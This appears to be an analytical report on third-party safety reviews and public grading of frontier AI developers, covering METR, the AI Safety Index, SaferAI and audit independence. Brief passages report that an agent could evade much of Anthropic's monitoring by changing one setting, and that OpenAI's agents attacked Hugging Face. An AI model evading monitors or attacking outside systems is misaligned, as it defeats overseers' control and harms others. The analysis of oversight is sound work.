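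The option to leave silently is probably the most serious of these. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would have seen the same four names. The option also gave the companies that stayed some bargaining power, because METR knew they could leave if it pressed too hard on a redaction. But METR had a reason to offer it, because the process had no established template and companies might not have agreed to a first attempt they couldn't leave.

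The lack of comparisons makes follow-up harder. Outsiders can't read the private reports or check whether a company acted on their advice. Unless the next public report includes more detail about each company, readers won't be able to tell which ones improved.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and 80,000 Hours expected it to include any company willing to take part. As of 20 November, METR appears not to have announced a second round with several companies. It could have begun one privately, since companies would find it hard to leave unnoticed once they had been publicly named as participants.

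By then, METR had assessed one company in depth. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR used staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied from mid-August to late October. The assessment covers one question at one company, so it does not replace a second round.

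### How quickly a finding goes out of date

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows by

growth = 2^(t ÷ d)

where t is the time since the review and d is the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. METR's earlier data, for 2019 to 2025, gave about seven. The table uses both.

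| Time since the review | Growth if d is 4 months | Growth if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (end of the pilot's window to publication) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 113 days (Anthropic's July models to METR's verdict) | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

If the length of tasks that agents can manage doubles every four months, agents that could manage two-hour tasks at one annual review would manage 16-hour tasks by the next. A monitor that caught the earlier agents might not catch the later ones.

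Public findings get older than the interval between reviews, because each report is already out of date when it appears. Suppose a reviewer examines a company once a year and always publishes 64 days later. On the day before a new report comes out, the latest public finding describes the company as it was a year and 64 days earlier, and the horizon has since grown by a factor of about 11.5. With half-yearly reviews, the factor is about 4.1. Cutting 50 days from the writing and negotiation would reduce that to 3.1. Shortening the interval between reviews by 50 days would have the same effect but would require more reviews. These figures support METR's request that developers allow timely publication, which is reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

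The doubling time could also shorten. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That index doesn't measure task length, so the figure can't go directly into the formula, but it is a reason not to treat four months as fixed. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly speed up progress. Cotra helped to lead the Frontier Risk Report but was writing in a personal capacity.

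### Why task length is a rough guide

An eightfold increase in task length does not mean eight times the risk, partly because the measurement is imprecise. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time a human expert would need (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Even after METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. At a four-month doubling time, this gap equals almost five months of progress. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

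The tasks also suit models' strengths. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but this is harder for work such as choosing a research direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for safety reviews because an agent would need judgement as well as coding skill to evade a determined investigation.

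Results on real work are mixed. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. Naam says that length, measured inside OpenAI at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that look better for the models. In March, agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So the length of task that the agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Doubling every four months would have multiplied it by 3.4. The figures are compatible with that rate but don't establish it. Naam could also be right, since agents may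 complete longer tasks occasionally well before they can do so reliably.

Risk also depends on safeguards, which can change much faster than capability. If a developer gives its agents access to new machines, the risk may jump immediately even though the model is the same. Growth in task length is therefore better evidence that a capability finding is out of date than that a company has become more dangerous. But even at the slower doubling time, task length more than triples in a year, so a reviewer would need a good reason to assume that last year's tests still apply.

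### GovAI's design for compliance reviews

Some findings stay valid for longer. If a reviewer establishes that a developer kept its promises between January and June, that finding will still be true in December. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), published by GovAI, discusses reviews of this kind, in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

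Compliance is worth checking because readers of a framework otherwise have to assume that the company does what it promises, though a company with a weak framework could still pass a compliance review. When the paper appeared in May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

According to the paper, compliance reviews are likely to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks it lists are the risk of leaking sensitive information, the expense, and damage to the company's reputation, and it suggests that practices from other industries could partly reduce them. Counting reputational damage as a drawback is questionable, since a company that breaks its promises arguably deserves some.

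The design consists of six questions. The right-hand column shows what the developer and the reviewer might have to decide if a framework promised that staff would read every serious flag from the agent monitor within a day. These examples are not the paper's own options.

| Question in the paper | A decision about the monitoring promise |
|---|---|
| Who could conduct the review? | Whether to hire an audit firm, a research nonprofit or both |
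| What information could the reviewer consider? | Whether to read only the written procedure or also to see the logs and interview staff |
| How could the reviewer assess compliance? | Whether one late reading is a breach or only a pattern of them |
| What could the parties disclose externally? | Whether the public gets a verdict, a summary or the full findings |
| How could the findings guide development and deployment? | Whether a breach delays the next launch |
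| When could the reviews take place? | Whether to check once a year, before each launch or after a missed flag |

For each of its six questions, *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* evaluates plausible options and then suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. A developer can start small and expand one part at a time. It could also choose the comprehensive approach where that is easy and the minimalist one where a strict check would hurt it. Anyone comparing two companies should therefore look at all six answers.

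When to review depends on what the findings are for. If finding a breach is supposed to delay a launch, the review has to finish before the launch. To find out whether staff routinely keep a promise, the reviewer needs records from a long enough period. An annual check could do this well, while a check just before launch would mainly show that the company complied when it expected a review.

### Cycles in use and the work they take

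The table lists the main cycles that developers and reviewers had adopted or planned by November 2026. The last column assumes that task length doubles every four months.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Cycle | Growth over one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Loss-of-control risk at several companies | First window in February and March 2026, repeat tentatively planned for late 2026 | About 4.8 times over nine months |
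| Anthropic's full risk reports | The developer's own argument | February and August 2026 | 2.8 times |
| AI Safety Index | Grades from outside the companies | About every six months | 2.8 times |
| Third-party check of Anthropic's policy | Whether the company followed the main procedures | About once a year | 8 times |
| International AI Safety Report | The whole field | Yearly, with interim updates | 8 times between full reports |

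The International AI Safety Report's editors also had to decide how often to publish, although the report does not review individual developers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they issued an early update because the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report. They cite research that found the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. They kept the annual report and added shorter ones between editions.

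Developers and reviewers could schedule each part of a review according to how long its findings stay valid. An annual interval, which Illinois law also uses for its audits, seems reasonable for decision-making structures and policy compliance, but is hard to defend for tests of what agents can do. Nobody has compared different intervals to see which catches more problems, so the evidence doesn't favour, say, three months over six.

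Reviewers may not have the staff for shorter intervals. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on the November assessment. If they worked on nothing else, they spent 44 researcher-weeks on one question at one company. The same effort at four companies twice a year would take 352 researcher-weeks, or eight people working 44 weeks each. Quarterly reviews would take 16 people. Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and METR warns on its time horizons page that it may measure some new models late or not at all.

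Frequent reviews also take up the time of the developer's staff, who may be the same people who have to fix what the last review found. Some fixes take much longer than others. Rein found that an agent could avoid much of Anthropic's monitoring by changing one setting, and the company fixed this within a day. Google DeepMind planned to require more than one person's approval for access to its models' weights, but in May 80,000 Hours still couldn't establish whether it had done so. A full monthly review would mostly repeat the findings that take longest to fix.

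A retest can happen sooner than a full review, and an embedded evaluator is well placed to do it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to CNA, the team has six people. If one of them found a weakness in the monitor, the team could test it again the day after the repair, and again when Anthropic began using its next internal model.

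## Public grading of developers from outside

An organisation that grades developers from outside needs no internal access and therefore no consent. It can grade a company that refuses all reviewers, repeat the grading as often as it likes and publish whatever it concludes. However, it sees little beyond what companies choose to disclose. These organisations choose indicators (specific practices to look for), collect public evidence on each, survey the companies to fill gaps, score the evidence or have experts score it, and publish the results with advice.

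### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misbehaviour by models it uses internally, so a claim about monitoring agents would count towards it.

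The Institute then chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered policies, research papers, test results and press reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A company can use the survey to describe a monitor it has never written about in public. The Institute can't check the description, and it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

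Seven outside experts received the evidence. Each graded the domains they knew about, from A+ to F, against fixed standards rather than by ranking the companies. They could give the indicators within a domain whatever weight they liked. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. On its scale an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. In the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI's overall score was

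(3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) ÷ 6 = 2.31

The six numbers are for risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of much more capable AI), governance, and information sharing. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four existential safety indicators would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators only 1/60.

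### Winter 2025 and summer 2026

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute used a panel of eight experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators. By July 2026, two of the experts had left and a new one had joined. The institute had also added Mistral as a ninth company and introduced two indicators in the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
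|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | |

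OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary. The published scores show that the Institute always rounds down. If it rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and Anthropic would have earned a B- both times, so the Institute could not have reported that no company did better than a C+. In the summer report, the Institute calls 2.28 a C+ in the results section but a C in the table.

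A change of 0.03 is also too small to interpret. If five experts graded OpenAI in each domain, making 30 grades in all, three grades that were one notch lower would account for the whole fall. A new panellist who graded OpenAI one notch lower in every domain than their predecessor would have lowered the score by twice as much. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the company changed or the panel did. The Institute could largely resolve this by publishing a second set of scores based only on the six experts who served both times and the five domains whose indicators stayed the same.

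Grades for single domains can mislead in other ways. The Institute reports that OpenAI "now leads" in risk assessment, but OpenAI's grade there fell from B to C+. It leads because Anthropic, which had been slightly ahead, fell further, also to a C+. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, although one expert judged in the same edition that the company's retreat from an earlier pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's winter score for that domain was 2.65, so a rise of 0.05 would have been enough for a B-.

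The falls for xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss in this way. xAI described how it protects whistleblowers in the winter survey, but it skipped the summer survey, the first it had missed, and its governance grade fell from D to F. Part of xAI's fall may therefore come from less disclosure rather than worse practice. DeepSeek answered neither survey, so its fall must have another cause.

### What became of the winter advice

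The Institute's indicators stayed mostly the same, so readers can follow its advice from one edition to the next. The table covers the main items.

| Developer | Advice in winter 2025 | In the summer 2026 list? | Situation by June 2026, according to the Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable and enforceable | Repeated, with a new request to notify authorities when a model crosses one | Thresholds rarely quantitative across the industry |
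| Google DeepMind | Define measurable criteria for thresholds | Repeated | The same |
| Anthropic | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones | Repeated | The same |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Establish and publicise a whistleblower policy | Repeated | None published |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework | Repeated | None published |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Consider signing the European Union's code of practice for AI | Dropped | No reason given for dropping it |
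| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Do more to prevent psychological harm to users | Dropped | Experts still cited lawsuits over self-harm and deaths |
| Google DeepMind | Stop hand-picking and paying external evaluators | Dropped | Experts still objected to payment |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Complete the Institute's survey | Dropped | Neither did |
| Meta | Complete the Institute's survey | Dropped | Meta did |
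| Meta | Make risk assessments broader and more rigorous | Dropped | Meta ran more internal and external evaluations |

The clearest result is that the Future of Life Institute had to repeat its advice on thresholds to the three highest-scoring companies seven months after first giving it. OpenAI told METR in 2025 that it had internal thresholds, so the Institute is partly asking it to disclose thresholds that may already exist. On the summer edition's web page, the Institute describes its recommendations as ways to raise scores "with relatively modest effort", but they include building a substantial safety team at xAI and reversing Anthropic's retreat on pausing.

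Readers can't tell why advice disappears from the list. One recommendation disappeared after Meta's survey answers made it unnecessary. The advice on psychological harm also disappeared, although the summer report still describes the lawsuits. The experts may have put newer problems first, or the panelist who had pushed for it may have left.

Neither full report records in its main text what happened to earlier recommendations. Both list "progress highlights" for most companies but don't link them to previous advice. The Institute has already collected the evidence, so adding a status for each earlier recommendation, as the NTSB does, would take little work. It would also show when the Institute had changed its mind.

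### Why a change after advice proves little

Meta is the company that did most of what the Institute had asked. It answered the survey, ran more evaluations and published a fuller safety framework, and the experts noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI. But they noticed it after a change in Meta's leadership, which could also explain much of the other improvement. The Institute also notes that Meta and four other companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta might therefore have made the same changes without being graded.

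A developer may also decide on a change before the advice appears. Anthropic said before the winter edition came out that it would soon publish its whistleblower policy, and it had done so by the summer. The winter edition mentioned this promise but did not recommend publishing the policy. If it had, the Institute's advice would now appear to have prompted a change that Anthropic had already promised to make.

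Better evidence would be a company's own statement that it had acted on the advice, or a change that only the Institute had requested. Completing the Institute's survey comes close to being such a change. The Institute advised three companies to complete it, and one did, but over the same period one of the five companies that had answered in winter stopped answering. With such small numbers, this is weak evidence that the advice had any effect.

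Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, made the stronger claim that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He pointed out that more than half of the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. The long-term rise suggests that companies care about the Index. But participation went from five of eight companies in winter to five of nine in summer, and filling in a questionnaire is far easier than adopting a binding threshold. Tegmark's claim about internal discussions could be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

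### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI grades only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them against set limits, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

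SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones, so a company that says it "will" monitor its agents gets more than one that says it "may consider" doing so. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. For each of the 780 scores, SaferAI published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company can therefore point to the exact judgement it disputes, which it can't do with a letter grade averaged from confidential opinions.

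| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest of the twelve) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
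| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is the most useful for anyone writing recommendations. It shows that a hypothetical company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The gap is widest in governance. For example, most of the frameworks don't mention an executive risk officer, but Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar post. The Future of Life Institute was therefore asking for something a direct competitor already had when it told Google DeepMind to appoint such an officer.

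Stelling and colleagues score only whether a commitment is present, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was set far too high. Their scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments. They report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A framework written with the grader's help will tend to match the grader's criteria, and that may well have made G42's framework better. But SaferAI was grading work it had contributed to, so it should have left G42 out of the ranking or had someone else score it.

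SaferAI's ratings and the Index are not fully independent. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the Index's safety frameworks domain, and for the summer edition SaferAI also supplied the domain's evidence. The panel still reached different results. In winter it scored Google DeepMind at 2.45, close to OpenAI's 2.55 and well ahead of Meta's 1.62, whereas SaferAI put Google DeepMind far behind OpenAI and just below Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute their low score for Google DeepMind to its framework's discretionary wording. The panel seems to have cared less about wording or given more credit for the risks the framework covered.

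### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, launched an earlier scorecard, a website he made alone, without funding or an organisation behind him. He listed actions companies could take to improve safety and graded the companies on what they had done. He weighted each action, and each category of actions, by how important he thought it was. Some scores were very low, and no company scored above 5% on preparing to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers.

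Stein-Perlman later replaced the scorecard with one whose content he had redone from scratch, as AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* explains. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader told him that it was silly to base a percentage on guesswork, and asked what a score of 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That doesn't answer the reader's question, and the comparison with substitutes was open to dispute because SaferAI's ratings and the first AI Safety Index had also come out by then.

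Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, according to a notice there, which gives no reason and says he might return or hand it to someone else. The Future of Life Institute still used his list of companies' safety research for its summer 2026 edition, but had to add the newer work itself. Public grading can depend heavily on a few people, and companies have less reason to worry about their grades if they doubt the grading will continue.

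### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism is that outside grading rewards disclosure rather than safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. For instance, it doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish it. Disclosure can also change a company's rank. In the winter scores, Meta came sixth, with 0.85 for information sharing. Without that domain, its average would have been 1.15, ahead of xAI (0.97) and Z.ai (0.96), and it would have come fourth.

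Graders reply that disclosure is valuable in itself, because nobody outside can hold a company to a commitment it keeps secret. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. This is a good reason to grade transparency, but not to treat the grade as a measure of safety. The Institute could reduce the confusion by publishing separate scores for what companies disclose and what they demonstrably do.

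Another objection is that the weights are subjective. On SaferAI's figures, counting identification and analysis twice as heavily as the other two dimensions would put OpenAI first with 32%, ahead of Anthropic with 31%. SaferAI responds by publishing its weights so that readers can try others. The Institute prefers to let experts decide which indicators matter most, and it accepts that this makes their grades less consistent. Some results don't depend on how the domains are weighted. Anthropic would have come first in winter 2025 regardless, because it had the best score in all six. Rankings deserve much less trust when the scores are close, as in summer, when Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differed by 0.01.

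Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release open-weight models, because the businesses that use such models can add their own safeguards. The complaint has some basis, since one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But the Index has also counted the release of weights in a company's favour, as support for outside research, and two of the winter experts thought it should not. Mistral's openness also doesn't explain its lack of a published safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues say it had promised to produce.

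The Institute also has its own policy aims. Axios notes that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. The Institute replies that it chose the panellists for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they, not its staff, award the grades. It also publishes the evidence they saw. These measures protect against staff adjusting the results, but staff still choose the indicators and the panel.

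Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are particularly hard to defend: whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If experts weighed the ten evenly, these two would be worth up to 0.13 points of the overall score, more than four times the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+. A company can run careful tests and honest reviews while disagreeing with that statement, so the Institute should report endorsements separately from the grade.

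## Access, independence and the right to publish

Unlike someone who grades developers on public information, a reviewer needs the developer's permission to read a monitor's code or ask the staff on duty what they do with its flags. The developer can attach conditions to that permission.

Access is what the reviewer can see and do inside the company, including which models, code, records and staff it can examine, for how long, and how likely it is to get more access if something looks odd. Independence is the reviewer's freedom to reach a conclusion the developer dislikes without losing money or future work. The right to publish is the freedom to share that conclusion and the evidence for it with outsiders. A reviewer can have one of these without the others. For example, a consultant who works in secret for the chief executive may have full access but no right to publish, while the Future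 of Life Institute can publish what it likes but has little access.

In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out six conditions, known by their initials as ASPIRE, which include access and independence. The right to publish is not a separate condition, but developers and reviewers now argue about it as much as about access.

### Why deeper access tends to narrow publication

A reviewer who has read a company's training code could harm the company by accidentally revealing secrets that aren't in public documents, so the company asks for a confidentiality agreement, an early look at the draft and the right to make cuts. CNA reports that AI companies also fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This fear is reasonable, because few organisations can do this work and they tend to review several competitors. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

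Deep access also makes a reviewer dependent on the company's goodwill, since a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next request. METR has admitted that this pressure affected which redactions it contested in its Frontier Risk Report. Companies could also leave that process without saying so publicly.

The table compares five arrangements.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | What it could publish |
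|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Public material and survey answers | Anything |
| METR's advice on gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | A draft paper, test transcripts and a session with researchers | An account that OpenAI had approved |
| METR and Redwood Research's monitoring pilot, 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce's pilot, from December 2026 | A few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
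| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | The most capable internal models at four companies, with their raw chains of thought | Over 300 pages, minus non-public details that the companies withheld |

The Frontier Risk Report is an exception to the pattern, because METR had deep access and still published a great deal. No company could veto the public report as a whole. One likely reason is that METR was dealing with four companies at once and could have published without any one of them, which gave it much more bargaining power than a reviewer working with a single company has.

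Access to records is also of little use to reviewers who don't have time to read them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators still uncovered a lot, but finding nothing in six days would have been weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

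Who chooses the staff to interview also affects what a reviewer can learn. Suppose 5% of a large company's employees know that somebody switched a monitor off for a weekend. A reviewer who interviews 20 employees picked at random has about a 64% chance of meeting at least one of them (1 − 0.95 to the power of 20). The company knows who worked on the monitor, so if it draws up the list instead, the chance could be higher or it could be zero, and the reviewer can't tell which from the list alone.

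### Four parts of independence

People often treat independence as a question of who pays, but a developer can influence a review in at least four ways.

The fee for a review puts financial pressure on the reviewer, but other business with the same developer can create more. For example, a hypothetical firm that earns $10 million a year from reviewing a developer and $90 million from selling the developer's products has $100 million at stake when it writes an unfavourable report. If a pooled fund paid for the review, the firm would still have $90 million at stake.

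**Choice of scope.** On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Publishing priorities is useful because outsiders can criticise them, but assessors who work only on a company's list will probably miss the risks that the company has missed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge and to set their own criteria.

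**Choice of reviewer.** A company may choose the organisation that reviews it, approve the individual reviewers, or do both. Screening reviewers for security risks is sensible, but the same power would let a company exclude a known critic. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

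Developers should be able to correct factual errors in a report before publication. A reviewer loses independence when the developer can also change the conclusions, remove the evidence for them or delay the report until it is no longer useful.

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties can affect judgement. The evidence from METR's work is mixed but mostly in its favour. It has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions about risk, but its November verdict on the early-warning threshold was less favourable than Anthropic's own account.

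### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a review need to know how much confidence the reviewers' access justifies. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are the most developed attempt to show this. The table follows their summary, except that the third column states what a favourable result would mean.

| Level | What the audit requires | What a favourable result supports | Status in January 2026 |
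|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The system is as the company describes it, if the company has been honest and thorough | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | The auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company as a whole manages its risks roughly as it claims | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
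| 3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The same, with less room for mistakes or concealment | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | The claims would hold up even if the company had tried to mislead the auditor | Not yet feasible |

How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on the level of the audit, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and that an honest company always gets a clean report. If the audit would expose a hidden problem 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of one only from 10% to 8.2%. At a 50% chance of exposure it falls to 5.3%, and at 95% to 0.6%. A clean report from a shallow audit should therefore hardly change a sceptic's mind. But a fault that an audit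 finds is real whatever the audit's level, so limited reviews can still be worth doing.

An audit can be thorough without every auditor seeing all of the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having AI systems summarise what the company can't share directly. AI-written summaries are risky when the audit is meant to establish whether the company's AI systems are trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full report to boards and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version.

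Auditors have an incentive to claim that their audits reached a high level, a weakness in the scheme that the paper partly acknowledges. The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Until such a body exists, an audit's level is only the auditor's own claim. Several contributors to the paper also work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would get more work if auditing became standard.

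### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve shallow access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and how well its models are aligned. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

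Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators "access comparable to an employee's". They are to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to employees. If this happens, it would go beyond level 1, because the evaluators would examine the company as well as its models. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

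The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluation came out on the day of the announcement. Its signatories include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The letter's minimum conditions for independence, as quoted in The Straits Times, are that no frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with such companies, and that its payment does not depend on its findings.

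Accenture doesn't meet the condition on other business. In 2025 it agreed to a multiyear partnership with Anthropic that included training 30,000 people on Claude, and in March 2026 it announced a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Accenture also projected that its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double in the coming year. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no other customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it would be warning its clients about something it sells them.

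There is a case for choosing Accenture. It knows how businesses use AI, and a large firm can supply more staff than a nonprofit can. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The deal is non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised to name other evaluators within weeks, and by mid-October it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

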